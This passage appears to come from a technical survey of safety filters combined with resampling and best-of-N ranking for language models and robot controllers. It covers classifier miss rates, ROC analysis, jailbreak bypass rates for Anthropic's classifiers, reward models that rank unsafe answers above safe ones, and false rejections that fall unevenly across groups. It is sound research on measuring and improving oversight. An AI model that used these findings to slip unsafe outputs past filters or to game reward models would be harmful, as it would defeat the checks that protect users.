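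These calculations assume that each unsafe draw has an independent 10% chance of getting through on both prompts, but real miss rates vary. Suppose instead that the classifier misses every unsafe answer on one in ten difficult prompts and catches every one on the rest. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but users now receive unsafe answers about 9% of the time whether the system refuses or retries. All of them come from the prompts where the classifier always fails, and about 90% of the answers returned on those prompts are unsafe.

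A threshold chosen on one kind of question may also fail on another. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) set thresholds on school mathematics problems and applied them to other benchmarks. For one small model, the target was an error rate of at most 16% among accepted answers. On science questions, where the model was wrong 7% of the time without a filter, the three scoring methods gave error rates of 2% to 7%. On logic puzzles, where it was wrong 19% of the time without a filter, they gave 17% to 20%, so all three missed the target and did little or no better than no filter.

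### Why later tries are riskier

Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured how misses affect resampling on programming tasks. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks that add many tests to the few that originally came with each task. The original tests acted as the filter, and the larger set decided whether a program was really correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

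With unlimited tries, a model's accuracy is the share of its passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below the accuracy of GPT-4o, a stronger model, on a single try. Those models cannot reach that accuracy by resampling, however much computation they use.

The researchers then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. When the penalty was 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in this test, even though computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try at all.

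The share of faulty programs among those accepted rose with the number of tries, even though each draw is independent of the previous ones. This is because easy tasks usually pass at once, so the tasks that reach a second or third try are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on results for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the language model solves them on 87% of attempts, compared with 13% for hard tasks. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of faulty ones. By these figures, 16% of the programs accepted on the first try are faulty, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

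A safety filter has the same problem, because a rejection is evidence that the prompt is difficult. Suppose 99% of prompts are like the worked example and 1% are like the difficult prompt. The chance that the prompt is difficult rises from 1% to 14% after one rejection and to 72% after two.

| Try | Requests that reach this try | Unsafe share of answers accepted on this try | Requests that have received an unsafe answer so far |
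|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 1.7% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 0.92% | 16% | 0.43% |
| No limit | | | 0.68% |

A second try here produces an answer to 84% of the requests that would otherwise end in a refusal, but slightly increases the number of unsafe answers. A third try adds few answers, and about one in six of them is unsafe. With no limit on tries, the difficult 1% of prompts account for about 70% of all unsafe answers.

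A change of base policy can also change the miss rate. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 models, 1.5% of the faulty programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models do worse, because the two papers measure different things. A strong model's faulty programs are more likely to pass the tests, but it writes far fewer of them. If a weak model were wrong 90% of the time and a strong one 10%, then at these miss rates 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be faulty, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

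A classifier's error rates can change with the base model, and if the filter uses scores, resetting the threshold can correct for this. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score two Llama models' answers to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often than from the smaller one. After Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that each reward model accepted 90% of that model's correct answers, only nine did. Builders should therefore remeasure a classifier's error rates whenever the base model changes.

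### The ROC curve

Every threshold gives a different pair of error rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these pairs. Its horizontal axis is the miss rate, m, and its vertical axis is the share of safe outputs that the classifier accepts, 1 − f. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the classifier rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

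The line from the bottom left corner to a point on the curve has slope (1 − f)/m, which is the factor by which the filter multiplies the odds of a safe answer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that, for a given prompt, the accuracy of resampling depends only on the base policy's accuracy and this curve. The same is true of best-of-n when it ranks candidates by the classifier's score.

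Making the threshold stricter moves the filter towards the bottom left corner and increases the number of draws. If the curve leaves that corner with slope s, the residual unsafe rate approaches

u / [u + (1 − u)s].

On the difficult prompt, a classifier with slope s = 20 can't reduce the residual rate below 31% at any point near that corner. Reducing it to 0.5% requires a slope of about 1,800. The limit is above zero whenever some unsafe outputs still pass with the best-scoring safe ones as the threshold tightens. The residual rate falls to zero if the strictest threshold accepts some safe outputs and no unsafe ones.

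A test with few draws provides little evidence about this limit, because it uses a lenient threshold, near the other end of the curve. Suppose two classifiers each have a lenient setting that accepts all the safe answers and half of the unsafe ones. On the difficult prompt, both need 1.8 draws on average, and 82% of the answers they accept are unsafe, so the results at this setting can't distinguish them. At a stricter setting, each accepts half of the safe answers. The first now accepts only 1% of the unsafe answers, which reduces its residual rate to 15% but raises the average number of draws to 17. The second accepts 25% of the unsafe answers, and its residual rate stays at 82%.

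Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever a system's accuracy up to a given budget, two scoring rules can match it and then diverge as the budget grows, one reaching perfect accuracy and the other falling to zero. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, accuracy cannot fall as the threshold tightens. Even then, improvement at small budgets doesn't show whether accuracy will level off or become perfect.

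The theory was tested on mathematics problems, with open Llama and Qwen models both writing and scoring the answers. ROC curves estimated from 1,000 answers per question accurately predicted the results of resampling and best-of-n. On GSM8K, a collection of school problems, a 4-billion-parameter scorer and a 32-billion-parameter scorer gave the same accuracy at small budgets, but their results diverged as the budget grew. Resampling was more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, though this advantage disappeared at larger budgets.

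Which method works better can depend on the number of samples. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a scorer to choose which partial solutions to continue. This beat ordinary repeated sampling when there were few samples, but eventually did worse as the number grew.

Forecasts can still work if they include the classifier's error rates. Iyengar proves that with N candidates, misses can lower the probability of a correct result by at most N times the miss rate. With a miss rate of 0.1% and four candidates, the loss is at most 0.4 percentage points, so the classifier looks nearly perfect. With 1,000 candidates, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and is no longer informative. In tests with a simulated classifier, Iyengar used 32 samples per task to forecast results for up to 8,192 samples. Extending the early trend gave an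 average error of 7.6 percentage points, while a formula that included the error rates gave 1.9. With real program tests, the gap was smaller, with errors of 2.8 points for the trend and 2.1 for the formula. These forecasts use labelled data about the classifier's mistakes, so they don't contradict Dorner and colleagues' proof.

### Proofs that errors vanish

Some research reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, prove that an imperfect ranking system can make errors as rare as desired if it has enough candidates. They suppose that a perfect ranking would place every acceptable answer above every unacceptable one. The imperfect system is most likely to return the top answer in this ranking, and its chance of returning each lower one falls by a constant factor q per place. If a candidate is unacceptable with probability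 ε, the probability of returning an unacceptable answer from N candidates is

[(q(1 − ε) + ε)^N − q^N] / (1 − q^N).

With ε = 0.9, as on the difficult prompt, and q = 0.5, this is 60% for ten candidates and 0.6% for 100. By contrast, resampling with the classifier from the worked example never gets below 47.6% unless the threshold changes.

The difference comes from the assumption about ranking. Among 100 candidates for the difficult prompt, about ten are safe, so the ranking system has to slip at least ten places to return an unsafe answer. The probability of that is about 0.1% when q is 0.5, although the overall figure is higher because some sets contain fewer safe candidates. Adding candidates adds safe answers ranked above the unsafe ones, but doesn't make a slip of a given size more likely. A classifier with a fixed miss rate accepts about nine unsafe answers and ten safe ones out of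 100 candidates, and about 90 and 99 out of 1,000, so adding candidates doesn't improve the proportion.

Farinhas and colleagues show with a counterexample that this assumption matters. If the chance of returning an answer instead falls linearly from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the error rate falls only from ε to about ε² as N grows. For ε = 0.9, it levels off at about 81%, even though the system is better than random.

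Independence between candidates matters less for the final result. Farinhas and colleagues also prove that errors vanish when some prompts are harder than others, as long as every prompt has some chance of an acceptable answer. But errors can fall slowly. In their programming test, the fitted curve implies that ten times as many candidates would only halve the error rate, even with a perfect ranking system. The theory fitted the results reasonably well for up to 200 programs per task and 50 translations per sentence, but this doesn't show that errors would keep falling with more candidates. They also acknowledge that there is no simple way to tell whether a real ranking system meets their assumptions.

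Voting can also appear to remove errors. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a customer service chatbot that had to keep a password secret. Several copies of a language model judged each response, and the chatbot wrote a new one if too many disapproved. To estimate how often these judgments were wrong, they collected 50 responses to one prompt, 11 of which revealed something about the password, and had each response judged 50 times. The model approved safe responses 95.3% of the time and unsafe ones 18.4% of the time.

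If every vote were independent, five checkers with these rates would all approve an unsafe response 0.02% of the time and a safe one 79% of the time. Requiring unanimous approval would then reduce the residual unsafe rate from 22% to less than 0.01%. By similar reasoning, Watts and Sokol calculated that a suitable voting rule could reduce failures to one in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked response.

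However, some unsafe responses are more likely than others to be approved. When Watts and Sokol gave each of the 50 responses its own approval rate, the estimated resources needed to reach an unsafe rate of one in a trillion rose to about 160 times those needed for an unchecked response. Both estimates rest on only 11 unsafe responses, so they can't account for a rare unsafe response that nearly every checker would approve. In the actual test, which used six checkers and generated a new response after four disapprovals, 32 of 1,000 accepted responses were unsafe. This 3.2% rate fell between the two predictions for that voting rule, 2.2% and 4.2%, but was far above one in a trillion.

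Adding votes removes random disagreement but not shared mistakes. With a simple majority rule, the miss rate approaches the share of unsafe outputs that more than half of all checks would wrongly accept. If 5% of the chatbot's unsafe responses were in this group and every safe response passed, the residual rate would stay at about 1.4% however many votes were added.

Iyengar found both random and shared mistakes among eight language models that judged answers written by a Llama model. On mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.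 In general, voting improves the accuracy of unlimited resampling only if it raises the ratio of (1 − f) to m, the same slope that the ROC curve shows.

### Uneven false rejections

As the worked example showed, false rejections also change which safe answers people receive, because the filter reweights each group of safe answers by its acceptance rate. The odds between groups shift by the same amount whether the system resamples or refuses after one rejection, but if it refuses, some users get no answer because the filter rejected a good one.

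The effect is different when the acceptance rate depends on the user. Suppose someone writes in a dialect, the model replies in it, and the classifier accepts only 70% of safe answers in that dialect, compared with 99% of other safe answers. If the system refuses after one rejection, that user gets an unnecessary refusal 30% of the time, compared with 1% for others. Allowing three tries would reduce that user's rate to 2.7% if each rejection were independent, but it wouldn't help if the classifier reacted to the dialect and rejected every candidate.

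In 2021, Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, gave higher toxicity scores to tweets in African-American English than to tweets in white-aligned English. They then used the tweets as prompts for an unfiltered language model and generated 25 continuations of each. The classifier labeled at least one continuation toxic for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters judged a sample of the continuations and gave the two groups almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

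Text about minority groups also caused false alarms. After the strongest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the outputs that the classifier scored as probably toxic contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the outputs with high toxicity scores from heavily filtered models to be harmless. Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text in African-American English and text about female actors, Hispanic Americans and other groups, and it got worse by more than it did for the corresponding majority groups. These last results come from a model trained on filtered data, so they don't measure the effect of filtering finished answers.

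The 2021 figures can't be applied to current guard models, but false rejections are still uneven. The safety monitors described earlier flagged two to nearly four times as many harmless prompts in one collection as in another. That comparison covered collections of prompts, not groups of people, so a builder still has to measure a current filter's acceptance rate on safe text by and about each group.

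### Error rates of a deployed filter

Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with classifiers that check both users' requests and the model's answers, and it has published both kinds of error rate for them. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in automated tests of the first version, attempts to bypass the model's safety training succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers missed about 5% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

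The first version refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased compute by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues say this limited its practical use. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that needs less compute. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activations screens all traffic, and a stronger one examines only the suspicious exchanges. This increases compute by about 1%, and the full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

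Even with a low false rejection rate, most of a filter's refusals can be unnecessary. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of harmful requests. If it also refuses 0.38% of harmless requests, it refuses about 40 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If it instead flags 0.05% of all traffic and still catches 95% of harmful requests, it refuses about four harmless requests for every harmful one.

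The published catch rate also depends on what the system does after a rejection. If it kept drawing new answers in the automated test until the classifiers accepted one, about 24% of attempts would succeed instead of 4.4%, assuming that every draw had the same 86% chance of being harmful and that misses were independent. Retrying is most dangerous on attempts like these, where most draws are harmful.

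### Errors over many steps

An agent that takes many actions gives the filter many opportunities to fail. If an unsafe action gets through with probability r at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure in T steps is

1 − (1 − r)^T.

If classifier errors are independent and occur at a rate of r = 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one error in 500 steps is 39%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires an error rate of at most 0.002% per step, which takes a very large test to confirm.

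If failures tend to occur together, the probability that a task has at least one can be lower. In the extreme case, one task in 1,000 fails at every step and the others never fail, so that probability is 0.1%. At the other extreme, if no task fails more than once, that probability is 50%. The average failure rate per step therefore isn't enough to determine the risk for a whole task.

Retrying after rejections makes the cumulative risk of an unsafe action grow faster. Suppose an agent's steps have the same mix of easy and difficult cases as the prompts in the earlier table. Over 50 steps, the probability of at least one unsafe action is 13% if the agent skips an action after one rejection, and 29% if it keeps proposing new ones until the filter accepts one.

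False rejections accumulate in the same way. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.38% of harmless steps would interrupt 85% of harmless 500-step tasks at least once, and one that blocks 0.05% would interrupt 22%. A rate that is barely noticeable in chat can therefore make a long task unreliable, especially if a single refusal ends it.

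## Ranking what the filter lets through

When several candidates pass the filter, the system has to choose one of them. A random choice leaves the residual unsafe rate unchanged. Many systems instead use constrained best-of-N, which draws N candidates, drops those the classifier flags as unsafe, and returns the remaining one that a reward model scores highest, or refuses if none remains. This ranking step can make unsafe answers much more or much less common, even though the filter stays the same.

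### Contamination and amplification

In August 2026, Wachi and colleagues divided the risk of this procedure into two parts. Contamination is the unsafe share of the accepted outputs, which depends on the classifier and the base policy. Amplification is the increase in that share when the system ranks the accepted candidates. Safety hacking occurs when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter. It can happen without amplification, but ranking can make it nearly certain where it was once rare.

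Suppose the filter accepts every draw for some prompt, and 1% of draws are unsafe. The table shows how often the system returns an unsafe answer under three rankings.

| N | Unsafe answers outscore all safe ones | Scores unrelated to safety | Safe answers outscore all unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% | practically 0 |

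If the unsafe answers outscore all the safe ones, the system returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of its N samples is unsafe, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

Scores usually overlap more than this. To handle the general case, pick any score t as a bar. Let S(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, accepted and scores above t, and let U(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. An unsafe answer is certain to win if at least one unsafe candidate clears the bar and no safe candidate does. Therefore

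P(unsafe answer returned) ≥ (1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N.

The first term is the probability that no safe candidate clears the bar, and the subtracted term removes the cases in which no unsafe candidate clears it either. By the same reasoning, a safe answer is certain to win if at least one safe candidate clears the bar and no unsafe one does, so

P(unsafe answer returned) ≤ 1 − (1 − U(t))^N + (1 − U(t) − S(t))^N.

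Both bounds hold for every t, so we can try many bars and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. If S(t) is 0.1%, U(t) is 0.5% and N is 500, the probability is between 56% and 97%. In the 1% example, placing the bar at the highest safe score gives S(t) = 0 and U(t) = 0.01, so the lower bound is 63%, as in the table.

The probability approaches 1 as N grows if the bar can rise with N in such a way that

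N · S(t_N) → 0 and N · U(t_N) → ∞.

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe candidates above the bar. Under this condition, the ratio of unsafe to safe candidates above the bar grows without limit as the bar rises. Only the highest scores matter, so unsafe candidates can score worse on average and still supply the top-ranked answer.

A more accurate filter delays this outcome but does not prevent it. If a share ε of draws is unsafe, accepted and scored above every safe answer, then ln(1/δ)/ε candidates are enough to return an unsafe answer with probability 1 − δ. With ε at 0.1%, about 3,000 candidates make an unsafe answer 95% likely. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even as the average errors of both the classifier and the reward model shrink towards zero. Ranking selects exceptional draws, and errors on those few draws have little effect on the averages.

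In a simulation of this effect, 39% of draws are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe answers and 0.2 for the unsafe ones that pass. The reward model adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

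The tail condition explains why. At N = 8,192, we expect the filter to accept about 3,200 safe candidates and 82 unsafe ones. A safe answer needs an error of four standard deviations to score above 1.6, so on average only 0.1 of them do. An unsafe answer needs an error of only 1.4 standard deviations, so on average between six and seven score that high. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same error of 0.2, unsafe answers disappeared from the results by N = 32. A large N is therefore harmless if the reward model is no more likely to overrate unsafe answers than safe ones.

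### One filter, two reward models

The language-model experiment took 714 prompts from three collections used to test models for harmful behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, generated 256 answers to each prompt. Wachi and colleagues filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, and ranked the accepted ones separately with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork. To determine which answers were actually unsafe, they used a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections. They also repeated the Beaver test with ShieldGemma as the filter.

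The table shows the unsafe share of returned answers, excluding refusals. The last two columns split the unsafe answers at N = 256 into cases where every accepted candidate was unsafe and cases where an unsafe candidate outscored a safe one.

| Filter and reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe candidate to choose | Unsafe candidate outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
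| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Llama Guard 3, both reward models had the same candidates, filter decisions and safety labels, so only the ranking can explain why one raised the rate and the other lowered it. Testing only the filter would miss this difference. Beaver gave very high scores to a larger share of the unsafe accepted answers than of the safe ones, and Skywork did the reverse. Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project, which scores helpfulness and harm with separate models, so its training may have done little to lower the scores of helpful answers to harmful requests.

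These increases are far smaller than in the simulation. With ShieldGemma, the unsafe share of answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The two rates being compared have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, and Wachi and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence. The comparison leaves out refusals, which fell from 14.2% with one candidate to 1.3% with 256. As a share of all requests, unsafe answers rose more, from about 10.4% to 14.6%. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the answers counted as unsafe may have been harmless.

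The extra harm did not come with better answers. As N rose, Beaver's own scores for the returned answers went up, but the ratings from GPT-5 mini, which judged both safety and usefulness, went down.

### Ranking a robot's actions

The same problem can occur when the candidates are physical actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The test used 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which the robot has to handle objects correctly and avoid obstacles and human hands. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated the next five control steps of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task.

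Khattar and colleagues compared a perfect verifier, which used an exact copy of the simulated world, with three flawed ones. The first flawed verifier had errors in the positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. The second simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and the third simulated one that responded too strongly. These errors affected only the scores, not what happened when the robot moved. The table shows the results over all 60 cases, with ten episodes per case for each verifier.

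| Selection | Task completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no ranking | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, three flawed verifiers pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| – position errors | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| – response too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| – response too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, ranking with a flawed verifier did not make the robot more dangerous than no ranking. It achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

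Khattar and colleagues also report cases where sampling more candidates made the results less safe. They selected these cases after seeing the results, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with the verifier that overestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as N rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18% (from five to nine of 50 episodes). In a banana-placing task where the verifier underestimated the response, violations rose from four episodes in ten at N = 5 to eight in ten at N = 50. When they ran 18 episodes per case instead of ten, the human-safety pattern held, but a similar pattern in an obstacle task weakened.

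An unsafe action can rank first in two ways. In the first, which Khattar and colleagues call an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the penalty. This can happen even with a perfect verifier, and with any method that ranks by reward minus a finite penalty, such as the one Chittepu and colleagues calibrated. A hard filter removes these choices. In the second, a missed unsafe choice, the verifier fails to predict a violation that occurs, so no filter that relies on the same predictions can remove it.

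To isolate the missed choices, they used constrained best-of-N, which drops every proposal with a predicted violation and picks the one with the best progress score from the rest. They applied this rule to saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the verifier with position errors. The number of missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may be because the count leaves out decisions at which no proposal looked safe. There were 268 of these with five proposals and none with 75, so the larger count includes difficult situations that the smaller one left out.

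The other two verifiers showed the same trend without this complication. In separate episodes with the ordinary weighted score, missed choices rose from 17 to 50 when the verifier underestimated the arm's response and from 16 to 42 when the verifier overestimated it. The number of decisions changed by less than 1%. Together with the overall fall in violations, this suggests that a larger N helps the robot avoid dangers its verifier can predict but exposes it to more dangers the verifier can't predict.

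### Limiting concentration

One remedy is to stop the ranking from moving too far from a random choice among the accepted outputs. Let ρ be the base policy conditioned on the accepted set, and let κ be its unsafe share, which is the contamination. Let q be the distribution after ranking, and let w(y) = q(y)/ρ(y) be the factor by which ranking changes the probability of each output. The chi-squared divergence measures how unevenly it does so:

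χ² = E_ρ[(w − 1)²].

The average of w under ρ is 1, because q sums to one. The change in the unsafe share is therefore

q(unsafe) − κ = E_ρ[(w − 1) · (1[unsafe] − κ)],

where subtracting κ makes no difference because w − 1 averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of 1[unsafe] − κ is κ(1 − κ), which gives

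q(unsafe) ≤ κ + √(χ² · κ(1 − κ)).

N does not appear in this bound. A system that holds χ² fixed can compare as many candidates as it likes without any further rise in the worst case. For a contamination of 1%, the bound gives the following limits:

| χ² | Largest possible unsafe share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 20.9% |
| 99 | 100% |

A distribution that raises the probability of every unsafe output by one factor and lowers that of every safe output by another reaches these limits exactly, so no tighter bound follows from κ and χ² alone. Ordinary best-of-N with continuous scores has χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which grows roughly as N/2. At N = 100, χ² is 49 and the upper bound on the unsafe share is 71%, not far above the 63% in the worked case.

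Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed a selection method around this divergence. They studied reward models without a safety filter and proved that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, by an amount proportional to the reward model's typical error times √N. Their alternative maximises the average score minus a penalty for χ², and its solution multiplies the probability of each output by

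max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where r is the score, β sets how cautious the method is, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor grows in a straight line with the score, while in a tilted distribution it grows exponentially, so one greatly overrated answer gains less. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism, because it guards against high scores on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. They prove that for any fixed β the method's guarantee holds however large N becomes.

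Wachi and colleagues apply the same rule to the candidates that pass the filter, after cutting off extreme scores. If the remaining scores span a range R, then χ² is at most R/β. In their simulation, R was 4 and β was 1, so with 2.5% contamination the unsafe share could be at most 34%. The measured share was between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. Reducing β to 0.02 made the method behave more like best-of-N, and the unsafe share at N = 8,192 rose to 15%.

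This remedy can't remove contamination, and it can be less safe than doing nothing. In the language-model experiment, it kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random choice when Beaver ranked the answers. With Skywork at N = 256, however, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain constrained best-of-N. Skywork's ranking favoured safe answers, so limiting its influence reduced that benefit. A builder therefore needs to know whether the reward model favours safe or unsafe answers before deciding whether to limit its influence. The analysis also assumes independent draws, and a search that uses scores to steer the next candidates could amplify errors more.

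### The case for tuned best-of-N

Sriraman and Block argue that best-of-N needs less correction than Huang and colleagues suggest. Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward, but people usually train reward models by comparing pairs of answers, so only the order of the scores is meaningful. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the returned answer beats a fresh draw from the base policy. If the reward model misjudges a share ε of pairs, best-of-N loses at most about N · ε · ln(1/ε) in win rate, plus a term that shrinks as more draws make good answers easier to find. They prove that, with a well-chosen N, no other way of selecting from the same draws does much better in the worst case.

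The argument is sound for general quality, but an N that is good for the win rate can be bad for safety. Take the earlier prompt where 1% of accepted draws are unsafe, and suppose the reward model ranks safe answers perfectly but places unsafe answers above them instead of below. The win rate then peaks at 82% with N = 9, where 8.6% of returned answers are unsafe. Keeping that share under 2% requires N = 2, which lowers the win rate to 66%. The win rate counts an unsafe answer as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull answer that loses, so the gain from better safe answers hides the rise in unsafe ones.

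To prevent reward hacking, in which the selected answers exploit errors in the reward model, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and choosing one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. For large N, this samples from the base policy conditioned on a score in the top 1/M, so no output can become more than M times as likely as it was under the base policy. If 1% of the answers that pass a filter are unsafe and M is 10, the rule returns an unsafe answer at most 10% of the time, for any N that is a multiple of 10. The chi-squared bound for the same distribution would allow 31%. The rule is also simpler than Huang and colleagues' rule, which can do arbitrarily worse by win rate. But M now has to be chosen as carefully as N was before, and a builder who cares about harm has to choose it based on the share of returned answers that are unsafe.

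### Softmax selection

Soft best-of-n, described earlier, picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches a tilted distribution, so the unsafe share levels off at a value that depends on the scores. If all unsafe answers score δ higher than all safe ones, the odds of an unsafe answer grow by a factor of exp(λδ). With 1% contamination and δ = 1, the unsafe share levels off at 7% for λ = 2 and at 60% for λ = 5. With δ = 3, even λ = 2 gives 80%. Softmax selection therefore doesn't protect against a reward model that greatly overrates a few unsafe answers, unless the builder also caps the scores.

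Khalaf and colleagues provide a way to choose λ. They prove that as selection gets stronger under best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for that turning point using a set of answers with known true rewards. In one test, they reversed the relationship between the reward model's scores and the true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ then raised the average true reward by about 10% compared with best-of-n. If a higher score always means a worse answer, the best λ is zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

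HedgeTune needs true rewards, which for safety means reliable labels on rare answers that the classifier has misclassified. It also maximises an average, so it has the same weakness as the win rate when a few answers are very harmful.

Khattar and colleagues tried several strengths of softmax selection on the robot, again with 75 proposals. The best setting depended on the verifier's error:

| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, softmax | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, softmax |
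|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Response too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Response too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The improvements are modest but consistent. Each row uses a different strength, picked from four after the results were in, and with 600 episodes per setting, a four-point difference could partly be chance. For both response errors, softmax selection with a flawed verifier completed more tasks safely than best-of-75 with the perfect verifier, which completed 49.8% safely. The perfect verifier correctly predicts only the next five steps, and the action that scores best over those steps is not always the best for the whole task.

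### Penalising uncertain scores

The methods so far treat all high scores alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores that seem least reliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the base policy. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the size of its error, α, indicates how far an answer is from what the reward model can judge well. The system then ranks by

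r(y) − λα(y).

The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates. The network was trained only on school math problems from GSM8K. The table shows accuracy with all 512 candidates.

| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (general reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

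Ranking by reward alone reached 79.3% on GSM8K, then declined as the number of candidates grew. The penalty prevented most of this damage. But on the two harder sets, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and returned the most typical answer. The builder has to know where the reward model is still informative, because the combined score helps only there.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they tested it only on reasoning, and it may not transfer. In one of their examples, the penalty caught a wrong answer that also broke the required format, which made it easy to recognise as unusual. An unsafe answer that gets past a classifier may look ordinary, especially on a prompt where the base policy often answers harmfully. The penalty would then not lower its score, and might instead lower the score of a carefully worded safe answer.

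### Recalibrating the weights

A system that combines several scores can give less weight to the unreliable ones. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, multiply each score by a weight, add the results and choose among the candidates by softmax or by taking the highest total. They fit the weights on a few hundred examples with known answers, adjusting them step by step to raise the average true reward. The weights can be negative. In a test with multiple-choice science questions, a simulated reward model that was right less than 40% of the time still helped show which answer to avoid.

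Wang and colleagues combined the scores of four small language models on GSM8K. When the weakest model wrote the candidates, average accuracy was 43.7% for a single answer, 59.4% for the best version of ordinary best-of-N, and 62.8% with fitted weights. When the strongest model wrote them, accuracy was 84.5% for best-of-N and 84.3% with fitted weights. Their analysis shows that adding scorers helps much less when the scorers tend to make the same mistakes. They did not test the method on safety.

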